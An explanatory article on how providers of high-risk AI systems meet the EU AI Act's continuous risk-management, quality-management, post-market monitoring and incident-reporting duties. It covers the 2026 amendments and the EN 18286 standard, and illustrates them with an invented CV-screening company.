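# Continuous risk assessment in the quality management of high-risk AI systems

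## What the law requires of a provider, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on some systems (chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are talking to a machine). Most AI systems face no requirements; the European Commission's FAQ repeats an estimate of 85%, made when the Act was proposed. High-risk AI systems are allowed, but a company may sell one only if it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

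Some of these duties continue after the sale. For as long as its customers use the system, the company must keep looking for risks, correct what it finds and, in serious cases, inform a public authority. It does this through a continuous risk assessment programme, a standing process for finding, judging and reducing the system's risks before and throughout its use. The programme combines three duties that the Act sets out separately in Articles 9, 72 and 73.

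### Which systems are high-risk, and who must act

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The first concerns products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I to the Act, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and names uses in each that the legislators considered dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's example from employment is software that sorts CVs.

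The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law in July 2026 to narrow the product route. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery now falls under its own sectoral law, which is to include corresponding AI requirements.

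A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves the result of work that a person has already completed. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people. Recruitment tools will seldom qualify for it. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking as high-risk, and the Commission reasons that one candidate-matching system cannot use the exceptions because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates the same way. Those guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European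 Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a screening tool for its own personnel department is both. A provider outside the EU that sells into the EU market has the same duties as one inside.

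### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells a CV-screening system to 40 employers in five EU countries. The system scores 50,000 applications a month and shortlists 10,000 of them (20%). The number of qualified applicants is also 10,000, but the system wrongly rejects 800 of them (8%) each month. The company is the provider, the employers are the deployers, and the system is high-risk because it filters job applications.

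The law puts so much weight on the provider because it may be able to detect errors that individual employers miss. If 800 qualified people miss the shortlist, then 800 unqualified people are on it, and the system still sorts 48,400 of 50,000 applications correctly, or 96.8%. Across 40 employers, the wrong rejections average 20 per employer each month, out of 1,250 applications. An employer that never interviews the people the system rejects has little chance of noticing those 20. The provider could see the pattern across all 40 employers, but only if it has arranged to receive the data.

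### Five duties that form a cycle

The quality management system required by Article 17 consists of the written policies, procedures and responsibilities by which a provider ensures that it complies with the Act. It must specify which managers and staff are responsible for what.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management system, a repeated cycle of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a rare but grave harm and a common but mild one can both matter (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

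A conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements before it is placed on the market. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the assessment alone or involves a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for the task.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows a plan to collect and analyze data on how the system performs in use. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

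Article 73 requires the provider to report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market. "Serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For a CV-screening system, a breach of fundamental rights law is the most likely of these, since it includes unlawful discrimination. The *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* by Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, assigns both monitoring and incident reporting to the provider; deployers have separate duties under Article 26.

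These five obligations are in different chapters, but in practice each one provides what the next one needs. Before release, the invented company identifies how its system could harm applicants. The system might reject qualified people, and it might do so more often in one group than in another. The company estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, changes the design to reduce it, and decides whether the residual risk (what remains after these measures) is acceptable. It then sets limits for testing, such as the largest share of qualified applicants whom the system may wrongly reject. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. If the system passes, the company completes the conformity assessment and declares that the system complies.

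Once employers start using the system, the provider monitors it. Under the European Commission's *Article 72* text, the data collected must allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements. The provider must therefore remain able to support its pre-sale declaration with new evidence.

Article 9(2)(c) connects monitoring to risk management by obliging the provider to evaluate further risks on the basis of the monitoring data. Without it, a provider could leave its risk assessment untouched after launch and collect monitoring data without using it in any decision. If wrong rejections rise at one employer, for example, the provider adds this to the risk assessment and may then have to change the design, tighten a limit, give employers clearer instructions or report to the authority. If the remedy counts as a substantial modification (a change that the first conformity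 assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose), the provider may also have to repeat the conformity assessment.

### Why one assessment before release is not enough

A test before release covers one version of a system, on one set of data, used by the people who ran the test, and all of these can change after release.

The inputs change first, often without anyone noticing. Applicants to the 40 employers may start writing their CVs with AI assistants, so that phrases that used to distinguish experienced candidates appear in everyone's application. The relation between a CV's wording and its author's ability has then changed, even though the software is the same as when it was assessed. This is called drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make the system perform worse.

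The way people use a system also changes. Recruiters who at first read a sample of the rejected CVs may stop once the shortlists seem good. An employer may start using the scores to decide on promotions, which the provider never intended. The Act addresses this in Article 9, which extends the risk assessment to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 72 requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. For example, an employer might add a chatbot that helps applicants fill in forms, and the screening system would then read text that another AI had shaped.

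The system itself may also change. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes those that adapt after deployment, and even a system that learns nothing in use receives updates from its provider. The European Commission advises providers to anticipate such developments in their risk management. Such changes are particularly awkward to manage when a system's outputs become its later inputs. If the invented company retrains its system on the people whom employers eventually hired, the 800 applicants wrongly rejected each month will be missing from the examples of success, and the next version may learn to reject similar people with more confidence. The Commission's warning that AI in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination is especially relevant here.

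Even if nothing changes, there is reason to keep assessing risk, because a system handles far more cases in use than in any test. If a fault affects one application in 20,000, the chance of seeing it in a test on 2,000 CVs is just under 10%, so the system would probably pass. At 50,000 applications a month, the same fault would occur two or three times a month on average.

### When the duties apply

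The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed that date.

| Systems | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market that providers intend for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

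The natural reading of the Act is that all the duties of the cycle begin together. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, risk management and quality management. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that none of them has to meet yet.

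The amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to systems already on the market only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the relevant date onwards. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, paraphrases this as substantial modification, a term defined in Article 3. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the amending regulation, whether a system was already on the market depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market. Later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design is unchanged.

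If the invented company lawfully sells its system to a first employer before 2 December 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged, it can keep signing up new employers in 2028 and 2029 without a risk management system or a monitoring plan under the Act. A significant redesign would end the exemption, and the company would then have to meet every high-risk requirement, including the conformity assessment. If the system were intended for public authorities, the company would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign.

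The legislators justified the delay by citing a lack of preparation, mostly by public bodies. They said that technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which made compliance costlier than expected. The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported in May 2026 that industry welcomed the later dates. The new timetable is still tight, because the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three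 months before the first providers need it.

The main objection concerns systems marketed before the deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider substantially alters it (quoted in Daily AI Bites' *EU AI Act Delays Create Regulatory Gray Zone*). She is right about the text of Article 111, at least outside the public sector. But the exemption predates the delay. The original version, printed beside the new one in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, already exempted systems marketed before 2 August 2026. The amendment extended that single cut-off by 16 months for Annex III systems and by two years for AI in products.

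The exemption also fits poorly with the reasons for continuous assessment. It rewards a provider for leaving its system's design unchanged, even though applicants, employers and connected systems will keep changing. A provider that finds a serious bias in an exempt system and redesigns the system to remove it may become subject to the full Act. A provider that does not look for bias avoids this risk, though EU data protection law still applies to the personal data its system processes.

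## Placing the programme in the quality management system

Someone at the provider must be responsible for carrying out each part of the continuous risk assessment programme and recording that it was done. Article 17 requires the provider to assign these responsibilities. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists thirteen elements, (a) to (m), that the written quality management system must contain at a minimum. The parts of the programme fall under eight of them.

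### Procedures, owners and records

The law specifies what the procedures must cover, but the provider can choose who runs them. The invented CV-screening company might divide the work as follows.

| Element of Article 17(1) | Procedure | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | Check every planned change against the original conformity assessment | Head of compliance | Change file, with the reasons for treating a change as substantial or minor |
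| (d) Testing | Test each version before release and at fixed intervals afterwards | Test lead | Dated reports naming the version and the data |
| (g) Risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks to applicants | Risk manager | Risk register and decisions on residual risk |
| (h) Post-market monitoring | Collect and review data from the 40 employers | Monitoring lead | Monitoring plan and notes of each review |
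| (i) Serious incidents | Decide whether an event is reportable, and report it | Head of compliance | Incident file, including decisions not to report |
| (j) Communication | Receive complaints; inform employers and authorities | Head of customer support | Log of messages and replies |
| (k) Record-keeping | Store all these documents and find them again | Records manager | Index with versions and retention dates |
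| (m) Accountability | Assign every procedure to a person and a deputy | Managing director | Signed chart of responsibilities |

Two of these elements are broader than their titles suggest. Under (d), the provider must test the system "before, during and after the development", at a frequency it sets in writing, so a provider that stops testing at launch does not comply. Communication under (j) extends to "other interested parties". For a recruitment tool, that would naturally include rejected applicants, who need an address where they can write to the provider directly.

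The remaining elements concern design, development, technical specifications, data management and resources. Data management, under (f), covers only what the provider does with data before marketing a system and in order to market it. Data from the 40 employers therefore falls under (h). Once the company uses that data to train the next version, (f) applies as well. Resources, under (l), include security of supply. If the company has built its product on another firm's language model, it needs a plan for when that firm retires the model.

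A single complaint can involve most of the entries in the table. Say a recruiter tells customer support that the system has rejected three nurses whom she would have interviewed. Support logs the message. The monitoring lead looks at that employer's figures, finds that wrong rejections have risen and asks for an extra test, and the risk manager revises the register based on the result. The head of compliance then decides whether the event is reportable and whether the planned repair would change what the conformity assessment covered. If all of them file their papers under one case number, an outsider can start from any document and find the others. Anyone judging such a programme can therefore check it quickly by picking one risk from the register and asking for the latest figure on it, the name of the person who read that figure, and what that person decided. The easiest record to omit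 is that of a decision to do nothing, but the company will need that record most if many similar rejections follow.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep its quality management documents available to the authorities for ten years after it places the system on the market, and most of the people in the table will have changed jobs before that period ends.

### Who may stop a release

Article 17 does not specify who may block a release or recall a system from customers. The provider must assign that authority itself in the accountability framework under point (m), and should do so before a disagreement arises.

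The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a rule in the code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each developer must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In the invented company, the head of product would own the risks, because her team can change the system, and the monitoring lead would supply her with figures. An internal auditor from outside both teams would check that the procedures work, and the board would oversee all of this. The code does not bind a maker of CV-screening software, but the separation is worth copying because it prevents the person who owns a risk from also certifying that it is under control. The code also requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities staff, money, computing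 power and access to information. The monitoring lead, for example, could not carry out the monitoring procedure without the employers' data.

The power to stop would belong to the head of compliance, who reports to the managing director. EU medical device law similarly requires a manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person makes sure that devices pass their checks before release, and the manufacturer may not penalise them for doing the job properly.

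This person should not answer to sales, because stopping and not stopping harm different people. Suppose an update would give employers faster scoring but raise the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 8% to 10%. Another 200 qualified people a month would miss the shortlist, an average of five per employer. The employers would hardly notice, and the applicants are not customers. A sales director whose bonus depends on delivering the update would weigh a definite loss of income against a harm that nobody would complain to her about.

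An officer with a veto and no revenue target is biased towards delay, since few people will blame her for holding back a good release. Written criteria, fixed before the tests, limit this bias. A right of appeal also limits it, provided that lifting a stop is harder than imposing one. The officer can act alone and at once, while the managing director can overrule her only in writing, with reasons that go to the board. Withdrawing a system already in use takes more preparation than cancelling a release. Forty employers would have open vacancies and no tool, so the company needs a contractual right to suspend the service, and the employers need another way to sort applications.

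### EN 18286, the standard for Article 17

A provider can write all this from scratch or follow EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's notice *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes as the first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, often at the Commission's request. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities normally presume that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

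CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission published the standard's reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The engineering portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that the Commission announced the publication on 19 October.

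CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 released for comment in October 2025, uses "quality" to mean that a provider meets every obligation the AI Act places on it. ISO 9001, the general quality standard used in every industry, centres on customer satisfaction. The invented system might do very well by that measure, because the employers who buy it get full shortlists on time and the 800 people wrongly rejected each month are not customers. Under EN 18286, the company cannot call its product good just because employers are satisfied.

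The draft has seven working clauses, numbered 4 to 10 (the numbering changed in the final version). Clause 4 covers identifying the legal requirements, the compliance strategy and documentation. Clauses 5 to 7 cover management's responsibilities, planning, and support such as staff competence. Clause 8 covers the product from inception through design, testing and data management, and clause 9 covers its operation. Clause 10 covers evaluating and improving the quality management system.

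Clauses 6.1 and 8.1 cover different kinds of risk. Clause 6.1 concerns risks to the functioning of the quality management system, for instance that the monitoring lead falls ill and nobody reads the reports. Clause 8.1 concerns risks that arise in making the product, which for this company are chiefly risks to applicants. A provider should keep the two apart, because a company could handle the first kind perfectly and still sell a discriminatory tool.

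Clause 9 covers most of what the programme does after launch, with separate parts on changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities. In quality management, a nonconformity usually means any failure to fulfil a requirement, whether or not it has hurt anyone. If the test lead skips a scheduled test, that is a nonconformity but not an incident. Recording such lapses lets the provider fix the procedure before an important problem goes undetected. Clause 10 calls for periodic review and improvement, during which a manager might notice that the same test has been missed three times. An annex on fundamental rights describes how to consult interested parties and estimate the effect on those affected. The company could use it to ask applicants' groups or trade unions about its criteria.

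### The dispute over legal effect

It is doubtful whether following EN 18286 gives a provider the presumption of conformity. Article 40(1), which creates the presumption for high-risk AI systems, refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which apply to the system itself. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the duties of providers. On a literal reading, a provider could follow every clause of EN 18286 and gain no presumption that it complies with Article 17. In its formal request for the AI standards, the European Commission likewise tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15.

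Yet that request also asked for a standard on Article 17. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission discussed Article 17 among the legal requirements for which a standard might give a presumption of conformity. The Act offers some support for this view. When a bank relies on its existing governance to satisfy the quality management duty, Article 17(4) requires that "any harmonised standards referred to in Article 40" be taken into account. The legislators would have had little reason to write that if they thought Article 40 standards were irrelevant to quality management.

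The literal reading still seems stronger. Taking account of a standard is less than presuming compliance from it, and the Commission cannot, by publishing a reference, widen a legal effect that Parliament and Council limited. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards also supports this reading. It says that requirements should cover the design and properties of products, not a company's competence or resources, yet the draft of EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources. CEN-CENELEC promise companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity", especially with Article 17, which is a fair description on either reading.

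With a presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts the invented company's quality management system must show what is wrong with it. Without one, the company must show that the system is adequate, though following a standard that the Commission has reviewed and accepted would be good evidence. A table that traces each of the thirteen elements of Article 17 to a procedure and a recent record would be a sensible precaution, because it would help in both cases. EN 18286 would not be sufficient for Article 9 under any reading of Article 40. CEN and CENELEC are still preparing a separate risk management standard for Article 9, prEN 18228.

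### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

Some providers already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The Commission concluded that this standard could not meet the requirements of Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its notion of risk with other ISO management standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's own objectives. Losing the largest customer is a risk in this sense, and so is missing a chance to enter a new market. The AI Act is concerned only with harm to other people. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. But it leaves the organisation considerable freedom in how to respond,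 whereas Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

A certified provider therefore keeps much of its existing system, including its document control, training records, internal audits and management reviews. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. To connect these routines to the Act, the provider has to add a procedure for deciding whether a change reopens the conformity assessment, a monitoring plan for checking continued compliance with the Act's requirements, and a way to recognise serious incidents as the Act defines them and report them to the market surveillance authority. The risk register probably needs the most work, since someone has to separate its dangers to the company from its dangers to applicants.

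### Small firms, medical device makers and banks

Article 17 makes room for three kinds of provider that would struggle with a new system or already have one.

Small firms may scale the quality management system to their size. The Digital Omnibus extended this express protection to small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that it simplified documentation duties for both groups. The provider must still keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A firm of twelve people may therefore put one employee in charge of four procedures and keep its register in a spreadsheet, but it cannot drop any element of the system. It also needs as much evidence as a larger firm would, because 50,000 applications a month expose the same number of people to error whoever processes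 them. Independence is the hardest thing to scale down. If the founder also does the selling, the company might give an outside adviser or a non-executive director the power to stop a release.

Medical device manufacturers may include the elements of Article 17 in the quality system that device law already requires. Many use ISO 13485, the industry's quality standard, and the draft of EN 18286 recommends building the EN 18286 requirements into those existing processes. These manufacturers already handle complaints, monitor their products after sale and report accidents, which prepares them well for the AI Act where the risk is to health. They have less experience with risks to fundamental rights. A manufacturer that tests the overall accuracy of its skin-cancer detector must also check whether results are worse for patients with darker skin, and treat any difference as possible discrimination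 as well as a matter of clinical performance.

The Act's wording is most generous to banks. If a bank is the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a credit-scoring model it developed for its own use, the Act treats its compliance with the internal governance rules of financial law as compliance with Article 17. But Article 17(4) makes an exception for points (g), (h) and (i), which cover risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting. These are the core of the continuous risk assessment programme, so a bank can reuse its committees and archives but must still build the programme itself. The exception makes sense because a bank's model controls usually look for loans that borrowers fail to repay, and they are good at detecting them. The bank has much less evidence about people the model turned away who would have repaid, because it never sees what they would have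 done. The CV-screening company has the same problem with its 800 applicants.

### Criticism of how the standards are made

Private organisations negotiate these standards largely out of public view, although the result can settle what the law requires in practice. In July 2025, the civil society organisation Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation alleged that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write AI standards and to ensure that consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public access to minutes and working documents.

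The complaint drew on two EU Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the European Ombudsman cited case law requiring the Commission to subject standard-setting to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out to the Commission that the Court had not decided whether the same holds for agendas, minutes and lists of participants, in a letter published under *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

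The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until its reference is published in the Official Journal, so the public's right of access to the law does not cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It said it had no information on the experts' affiliations because the drafting committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission described its supervision as close. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

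In response to the complaint about industry dominance, the Commission called industry's central role reasonable, because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. But it also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts, suggesting that industry was in the minority. That figure does little to answer the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant, and the complainant wanted to know whom the consultants work for. There is better evidence of outside influence on the quality standard. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for it, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning.

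Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of what they deliver. But she urged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions, which she publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission may soon have other means, since it has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

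The dispute immediately affects which documents a provider can consult. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when its reference appeared in October, so the judgment on public access now covers the finished text. The minutes that might explain what the drafters meant by a disputed clause are still not public.

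## Judging risks and setting alarm thresholds before release

Once a provider has assigned roles, the people in them have to identify what could go wrong with the system, decide how much risk is acceptable, and set the thresholds that trigger an investigation. Article 9 prescribes the steps but lets the provider choose the method and the acceptable level of risk. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which may limit that choice.

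### The four steps of Article 9(2)

Under point (a), the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when customers use the system as intended. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment face a hazard, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the draft's opening pages. For the invented CV-screening company, the hazard might be a scoring model that undervalues foreign diplomas. The hazardous situation arises when a nurse who trained abroad applies, and the harm is that she isn't invited to an interview. The company can intervene at each point by retraining the model, sending CVs with foreign diplomas to a recruiter, or giving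 the nurse a way to contest the result.

Under point (b), the provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm and evaluates the result. This step also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which *Recital 65* attributes to "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a recruiter might treat the score as the final decision.

A probability depends on which event the provider counts, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The 800 wrong rejections a month are 1.6% of all applications but 8% of qualified applicants, and the probability of at least one wrong rejection in a month is practically 100%. The company should use the 8%, because only qualified applicants can suffer this harm. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever interpretation suits them. For instance, a provider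 could count only observed harms and then collect very little data, which would give an estimated probability of zero.

Point (c) adds the risks that post-market monitoring reveals, and point (d) requires the provider to adopt measures. It is hard to defend limiting these measures to the risks identified under point (a), although that is the literal meaning of point (d). The limit would leave out misuse and everything learned after launch, whereas Article 9(5), in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which covers all the steps. Recital 65 also expressly includes foreseeable misuse.

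### The order of measures, and their limit

Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

The order matters because design measures work at every employer, while instructions work only where recruiters follow them. Suppose that one in five of the 1,000 rejected CVs closest to the cut-off each month comes from a qualified applicant. If the company lowers the cut-off so that all 1,000 join the shortlist, it prevents 200 wrong rejections a month, and the rate of wrong rejections falls from 8% to 6%. If it only advises employers to re-read those CVs, and half of the employers do, it prevents about 100.

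Measures can also conflict, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how they interact. If the company deletes applicants' sex and age from its records, it protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether the system treats women or older people worse.

Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider is not responsible for the risk that an employer ignores the shortlist and hires a relative. It can, however, reduce the risk that recruiters trust the scores too much, for example by displaying the scores less prominently or explaining how often they are wrong. Because providing information counts as a way to reduce risk, the restriction excludes less than it first seems to. A careful provider keeps the excluded risks in its register with the reason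 for each exclusion, so that an auditor can check whether it left out inconvenient risks.

### A worked register entry

"The system may treat applicants unfairly" is true as a risk, but it gives the monitoring lead nothing to measure. A usable entry names a quantity, a limit and a person. The invented company's entry for wrong rejections might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system scores some qualified applicants too low |
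| Causes | Few foreign diplomas and unusual careers in the training data; CV layouts that the software misreads |
| Person harmed | A qualified applicant, who loses an interview and probably never learns why |
| Estimated probability | 8% of qualified applicants (800 of 10,000 a month) |
| Severity | Moderate for one rejection, serious if several employers repeat it |
| Measures | Broader training data; a recruiter reads every CV that the software cannot parse; instructions to sample rejected CVs |
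| Acceptable limit | 10% of qualified applicants (1,000 people a month) |
| Alarm threshold | 9% of qualified applicants (900 people a month) |
| Owner | Head of product; the monitoring lead supplies the figures |
| Approval | Managing director, on the risk manager's proposal |
| Next review | Three months after release, then quarterly |

The causes may be the hardest field to fill in. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the provider of such a system may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, though the provider remains responsible for compliance. If the invented company cannot explain an error, it should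 enter "cause unknown" and rely more on testing and human review.

### Justifying and approving the limit

The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the company needs evidence for its 10% limit. It could compare the system with what would happen to applicants without it. Suppose the company asks experienced recruiters to sort a set of CVs that an expert panel has already judged, and the recruiters wrongly reject 12% of the qualified applicants. A limit of 10% keeps the system's error rate below theirs and leaves some room above the tested rate of 8% for ordinary month-to-month variation.

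But the system can do more harm than human recruiters with the same error rate. If a qualified applicant applied to five of the 40 employers, and each made its own independent errors at a rate of 8%, the chance that all five would wrongly reject her would be about three in a million. However, all five use the same system, and if it scores something in her CV too low, it will probably do so every time. Her chance of five wrong rejections could then approach 8%. The company therefore rates repeated rejection as serious, and the comparison with human recruiters supports the limit less than it seems to.

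People outside the company may notice such problems sooner than its developers. Under Recital 65, providers should document and explain their choices and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. Some deployers have a similar task under Article 27, which requires them to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Commission has drafted a questionnaire for them (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A guide to these assessments by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommends discussing severity and likelihood with the people who may be affected, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The company could hold the same discussion with a trade union or an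 association of jobseekers before it settles on 10%.

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who decides. The draft standard places the policy for setting acceptability criteria under management responsibilities, which suggests that the decision belongs near the top of the company. Here the risk manager proposes the limit, the head of compliance checks it against the law, and the managing director signs it. The head of product comments but does not approve, because her team has to meet the limit. The file should also record objections, since Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider defines acceptable residual risk and why it accepts each remaining risk.

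Approval of the limit must come before the final test. Otherwise a team that sees a result of 11% may decide afterwards that 12% is acceptable. The company also may not treat the limit as an allowance to use up. The faster update discussed earlier would raise wrong rejections from 8% to 10%. That would just meet the limit, but increasing a risk that the company knows how to keep lower is difficult to reconcile with the duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

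### From the limit to the test and the alarm

Article 9(8) requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a limit on how often an error may occur. In the example, the metric is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects, and the threshold is 10%. The pass mark for the test should be somewhat below 10%, because a sample gives only an estimate of the true rate.

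Software tests can verify only some of the measures in the entry. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, distinguish testing, which examines how a system behaves, from controls, which are safeguards in an organisation's processes, and consider the two complementary. The company can test whether broader training data has reduced errors, but it has to inspect the employers' procedures and records to find out whether a recruiter reads the CVs that the software cannot parse.

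The alarm threshold is set at 9% so that the company has time to look for the cause before the risk becomes unacceptable at 10%. If wrong rejections rose by half a percentage point a month, the alarm would go off after two months, leaving two more before the rate reached the limit. An alarm at 8.2% would give more warning but would go off so often by chance that people might stop responding. The company should fix the threshold before release, as it does the limit, because once 40 employers depend on the system, an investigation is inconvenient and someone will be tempted to treat a rate of 9.3% as normal.

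An average can hide a serious fault at one employer. Suppose an employer with 250 qualified applicants a month starts using an unusual application form, and the system wrongly rejects 75 of them instead of 20. Total wrongful rejections rise from 800 to 855, or 8.55% of qualified applicants, which is too low to trigger the 9% alarm. The register therefore needs a second threshold for individual employers. It should be higher than 9% because error rates fluctuate more in small groups. Comparisons between groups of applicants also need their own thresholds.

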